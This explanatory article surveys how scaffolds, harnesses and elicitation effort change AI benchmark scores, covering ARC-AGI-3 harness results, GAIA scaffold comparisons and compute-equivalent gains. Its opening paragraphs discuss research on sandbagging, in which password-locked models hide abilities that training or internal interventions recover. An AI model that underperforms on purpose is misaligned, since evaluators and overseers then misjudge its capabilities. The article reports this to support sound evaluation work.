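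Later work supports the main finding. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls training on correct examples the most widely adopted way to recover hidden abilities. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) matched the results of this training on eleven locked models by changing the models' internal values instead, recovering 94–101% of the hidden performance. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password locks may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises in other ways.

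The same method can test whether a low "off" score reflects unfamiliarity with answering directly. The experimenter would train the model on 1, 4, 16 and 64 direct answers to separate tasks and test it without the aid each time. A sharp rise after the first few examples would suggest that the model already had the ability, and a slow rise would suggest that it was learning a new one. This is harder to distinguish with one-letter answers, because even a hidden ability may take hundreds of examples to recover. A score that never rises wouldn't prove that the ability is missing, because the examples may be unsuitable.

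### Testing pretrained-only models for agent skills

Testing a model before it has learned to follow instructions or reason at length avoids some of these problems, but a pretrained-only model usually can't complete an agent task because it struggles with complex instructions and long exchanges. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) therefore turned successful agent and human work into questions that such a model can answer by continuing a text.

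For a bug-fixing task, a question might show the problem and the first ten steps of a successful repair. The model then either picks the best plan for step eleven from several options or writes the next command, which must match the original exactly. Some wrong options are plans from later in the same repair. Others are correct answers that a language model has made worse, for instance by leaving out a step. Most prompts begin with three solved examples to show the format. There are 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on web research.

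Qin and colleagues compared pretrained-only models' scores on APTBench and on general tests with how well the instruction-trained versions of those models repaired whole bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The general tests predicted the repair results much less well than APTBench did. For example, six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

The questions test single steps after a correct history, so the model never has to notice or repair its own mistakes. A high score is evidence that the model may become a good agent after further training, not that it can already finish a task. Format also still affects scores. On the bug-fixing commands, GLM-4.5 scored exactly zero, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. Qin and colleagues suggest that some models handle very long prompts poorly, but an exact zero may also indicate a formatting problem.

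A pretrained-only model may also have been trained on agent work, because some developers now include agent data in pretraining. Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8 on the software questions, while SmolLM3-3B, a model of similar size, averaged 24.3. Qin and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to agent data in pretraining.

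## How whole scaffolds change scores, and which score to use

An experiment that switches off a scratchpad or query tool leaves the rest of the scaffold in place. Outside such experiments, the whole scaffold often changes at once. A benchmark's organisers test a model in their own scaffold, the model's developer tests it in another, and customers build a third. The same model's scores can differ by tens of points between scaffolds.

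### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based visual games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that takes many actions to finish loses points.

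In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's native reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The table shows the results and cost of each run from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

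| Reasoning effort | Standard, score | Standard, cost | Provider Adapter, score | Provider Adapter, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

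The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and the higher-scoring run also cost less. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter added 61.5 points at no effort but only 35.9 at maximum effort, an interaction of −25.6 points. Astra's Standard score at maximum effort left room for a gain of only 37.3 points, so the smaller gain there doesn't show that retained reasoning and extra effort serve the same function.

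In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. With no native reasoning, it may have done more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may have reasoned in text that the harness threw away. But ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

### How OpenAI and ARC Prize read the gap

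OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives no score for either setting alone, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

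OpenAI argues that these settings represent the model more accurately because it trains its models to work with them and uses them in its own products. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cited the 99.9% score and called the benchmark saturated.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness score to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter score to measure how well a model performs with the context management its provider designed. It also says that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

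Both positions have merit. Human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage that people didn't have. But the Standard harness lets the model take notes, and deciding what to write down is a skill that an evaluator might reasonably want to test. Gemini and Gemma differed in this skill in the ALEM games.

ARC Prize had a separate reason to keep custom harnesses off its official leaderboard. The Decoder, a news site, describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That harness contained a person's knowledge of a particular game. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no such knowledge, so the result doesn't count against them.

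The choice of harness also affects claims about progress. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. Switching from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness added 54.9 points, and giving Astra the adapter added another 37.2. Separating the model's effect from the adapter's reliably would also require Sol's score with the adapter on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% can't be used for this because it comes from the public games.

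Later models have also come close to full marks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, then 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. The benchmark can therefore no longer separate the leading systems. The list has one figure per model and doesn't name the harness, so these scores don't show whether the leading models still need the adapter. It gives 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches the adapter result, and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which matches the Standard one, so readers can't safely compare all its scores.

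### Three scaffolds on GAIA

A benchmark run by its organisers usually has one or two harnesses. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, set out to measure the effect of the scaffold itself, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models on 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question, in three scaffolds:

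- ReAct: the usual single loop of reasoning and acting.
- Planner-Actor-Rater: a planner divides the task, an actor carries out each part with tools, and a rater reviews the progress and asks for revisions or ends the run.
- Planner-then-executor: the model writes a plan without access to tools, and a fresh prompt then gives it the plan to carry out.

The main measure was the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold. On the harder questions, the gap was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. These figures count failed runs as wrong answers, and a software fault had stopped about a fifth of the Opus runs in the two scaffolds with planners. When Starace left out the affected runs, the gap doubled to 28 points for Opus and rose to 22 for Sonnet.

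The 28-point figure is accurate only if the lost runs would have gone about as well as the others. If the fault mostly affected long runs on difficult questions, the true gap is smaller. A third analysis, limited to questions that every combination of model and scaffold completed at least once, gave results close to the lower figures.

The smallest gaps are hard to interpret because the highest score minus the lowest can never be negative. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had 3 points of independent noise, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores would still be about 5 points. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones may be only noise, although Starace notes that their confidence intervals exclude zero.

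The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser that kept its state between calls, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Some of the difference between ReAct and the others may therefore come from the tools rather than the planning.

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The results on the easier questions partly matched this prediction. Haiku, the weakest Claude model, had a gap of 23 points, while Opus had a gap of 13, or 3 without the affected runs. On the harder questions, Opus gained the most from the scaffolds with planners, at least when the affected runs were excluded. Those scaffolds made fewer tool calls than ReAct but recovered from mid-run mistakes more often. Strong models may need little help with easy tasks but still benefit from a planner on hard ones.

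Planner-Actor-Rater beat ReAct on the harder questions with the Claude models but not with Gemini or GPT-5.5. Starace attributes this to the model family. Differences in native reasoning may be a simpler explanation. Starace had registered a plan to turn reasoning on, but to save money sent no reasoning setting and treated reasoning as off for every model. Docker's documentation lists nothing lower than "minimal" for Gemini 3, so Gemini probably kept reasoning. If so, a separate planning stage would have helped most with models that had no other place to plan. Running the same comparison with reasoning explicitly on would test this.

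### One instruction and one scripted rule

Small changes to a scaffold can also affect scores. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, on ARC-AGI-3, AGI Maze (a set of labyrinths) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). The agent had the same code, prompts and tools in all three. It could write programs and keep files, and a short script restarted it whenever it stopped before finishing a task.

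Rodionov then changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it was having difficulty or was unsure. No person read the report, and the script resumed the same conversation with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary. With GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at two effort levels each, the mean ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 1.37 to 7.29 points. In AGI Maze, scores were higher with the new instruction in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.23 points. On Terminal-Bench, the changes were small, with some scores rising and others falling.

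The improved agent still scored below one that Rodionov had designed for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent had no extra information about the games, but its scaffold organised the records by level and attempt, gave the model instructions for describing how each game worked, and controlled when to restart a game.

To find out what part of this mattered, Rodionov moved one decision from the general agent to the script. The task description already explained when to reset a game, but the agent had to remember to do it. In the new version, the script reset the game whenever it ended. Rodionov compared the improvement with the original gap:

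share of gap recovered = (score with reset rule − score without it) ÷ (specialised agent's score − score without the rule)

Adding the rule to the general agent closed about 34–60% of the gap between its score and the specialised agent's. For example, if the general agent scored 30%, the specialised one 50% and the general agent with the rule 38%, the rule would have closed 40% of the gap. The rule gave the agent no new information, so the gain came from having software apply it every time. Similarly, models in the Hangman experiments kept secrets better when the scaffold forced them to update their notes.

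The higher scores came with higher token use, and without matched budgets the experiments can't show whether the gains came from better procedures or extra computation. Rodionov acknowledges this and claims an improvement only under the tested conditions.

### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

Many scaffolds make up for something a model does badly, such as planning ahead or checking its work. As models improve, they may do these things without help, and a fixed procedure may keep them from finding a better one. Rodionov connects this idea with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's case for general methods that make use of growing computing power. Some of what scaffolds did is already built into models. For example, Anthropic now recommends native reasoning over its own think tool in most cases.

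Astra's behaviour supports the idea. In the PRO-LONG harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added programs for combat and the patrols, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. A few years ago, a developer would have had to supply such tools. Rodionov describes two comparisons, one from Rodionov's earlier work on ARC-AGI-3, in which the choice of model often made more difference than the design of the agent around it.

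But a scaffold also supplies things that even a capable model can't provide for itself. A model can't remember text that the software has deleted, or run a program without an interpreter. The Provider Adapter gave Astra this kind of help, which explains how such a strong model could gain 37 points. The prediction is more plausible for advice on how to proceed than for memory and tools. Rodionov makes a similar distinction, noting that a capable agent may depend heavily on its harness without needing one designed for a particular task.

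The evidence is mixed even for advice. GPT-5.6 Sol still did better with the specialised ARC-AGI-3 scaffold than with the general one, although the specialised scaffold mostly prescribed procedures. In another test, Rodionov let the agent play seven tutorial labyrinths before the real one. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores at both effort levels. They raised the scores of the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower of its two effort levels and had small, mixed effects at the higher one. The weaker model was therefore less able to use the tutorials, even though it had more to learn from them.

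In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) found another case in which an aid helped only some models. Each model watched a hidden program play a game such as poker, then wrote a program to imitate it. In one condition, the model could also design opponents to provoke revealing moves. The researchers measured how far the imitation's actions were from the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

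| Model | Watching only | Watching and designing opponents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that such experiments help when the model is strong enough to use them. But DeepSeek gained more than GPT-5, which already did well by watching. An aid may help most when a model is strong enough to use it but not strong enough to do well without it. This is only a possibility, given so few models and one run per hidden program.

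Whether a stronger model "needs" a scaffold less can also depend on how the benefit is measured. Retained reasoning and compaction multiplied Sol's score by 2.9 and Astra's by 1.6, so the benefit was smaller for Astra as a ratio. It was larger in points (37 versus 25) and as a share of the points missing without the scaffold (almost 100% versus 29%). The two models played different sets of games, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but these measures can conflict on any test with a maximum score. Anyone forecasting that scaffolds will matter less should specify which measure they mean.

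### Gains expressed as training compute

A gain of 10 points may be large on one benchmark and small on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a model's training compute would have to grow to raise the score as much as the scaffold or other enhancement does.

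Suppose that models on a certain benchmark gain 10 points each time their training compute grows tenfold. A model scores 40% alone and 47% in a scaffold. The compute-equivalent gain is then

10^(gain ÷ points per tenfold increase) = 10^(7 ÷ 10) ≈ 5

The scaffold improves the score about as much as training the model with five times the compute would. A 13-point gain would be equivalent to using 20 times the training compute.

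Davidson and colleagues applied this method to published results for tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and training on generated data. Most of the enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. They were also cheap compared with the original training. Fine-tuning, for example, typically cost less than 1% as much. The researchers' lesson for regulation was that many people besides the original developer could make a released model considerably more capable.

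The figures are rough because they depend on how quickly scores rise with compute. If a tenfold increase in compute had raised the score by only 5 points in the example, the same 7-point scaffold gain would be equivalent to 25 times the compute instead of 5 times. The method also assumes a family of models that differ mainly in training compute. That described the models of 2023 better than it describes current ones, which get much of their skill from later training in reasoning and tool use. The method fails altogether near the top of a benchmark, since no amount of training compute could add much to a score of 99.9%.

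Some later estimates use other units. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Starace also cites Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of 4,766 papers. In the median paper, the tested set-up was 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That gap includes the effect of using older models as well as weak scaffolds.

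### Comparing models

Models should be compared on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget, and usually in a simple scaffold. Rahmani and colleagues ran all twelve of their models in the same minimal agent with a single command-line tool, so that differences in score would mainly reflect the models. They tested GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold separately, at high and low reasoning effort.

Using the same scaffold for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If one company trains its models to rely on retained reasoning and another doesn't, a harness that discards reasoning will hurt the first company's models more. According to The Decoder, part of the argument over GPT-5.6 Sol concerned whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. An evaluator can check for such problems by also running each model in its own provider's scaffold.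 If the ranking stays the same, the conclusion doesn't depend on which of these scaffolds is used, but if it changes, each model is better under different conditions.

Rankings may be more stable than scores. Starace cites Ndzomga, who compared 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but mostly preserved the rankings. Small differences between models still deserve caution, because the scaffold alone moved some GAIA scores by more than 10 points.

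### Predicting deployed performance

Someone who wants to know how well a product will work should test it in its own scaffold, with the same tools, limits and reasoning settings that its users will have. OpenAI advises developers who use its models to use the Responses API, retain reasoning and use compaction, and to compare models on evaluations that do the same. This makes sense for customers who will use those settings, but a customer whose software discards reasoning should expect results closer to those in the Standard harness.

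The test should also record cost, time and failed runs. Retained reasoning raised Astra's score and lowered its cost, while Rodionov's changes raised both scores and costs, so a higher score alone isn't enough to decide which scaffold to deploy. Starace found that Gemini with planner-then-executor was the cheapest combination at both levels and the most accurate on the harder questions. Comparing models only in ReAct would not have shown this.

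### Bounding what a misuser could achieve

To judge how dangerous a model is, evaluators need to know the best performance a determined person could get from it. A score from a minimal scaffold can be far below this. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official test but cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia, as TNW reports.

Evaluators therefore put effort into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance. In its paper on time horizons, which estimates how long a task models can complete, METR warns that good elicitation can make a very large difference and treats its own figures as reasonable lower bounds. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others. The lower bounds are therefore tighter for some models than for others, and part of an apparent difference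 between two models may come from unequal tuning.

A search for the upper end should include the provider's own context management, access to code and several different scaffolds. If the expected misuser could retrain the model, the search should also include some fine-tuning, since a few examples often recovered hidden abilities in the password-locked models. The evaluators should tune all of this on practice tasks and measure the result on separate ones.

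The best score found in this way is still a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model scores just below a dangerous level after a few days of elicitation, a team that spends longer may be able to get it past that level. Evaluators can allow for this by setting their alarm threshold below the dangerous level, with a margin based on how much their scores were still rising when they stopped. They can also repeat the test when new tools appear, even if the model hasn't changed.
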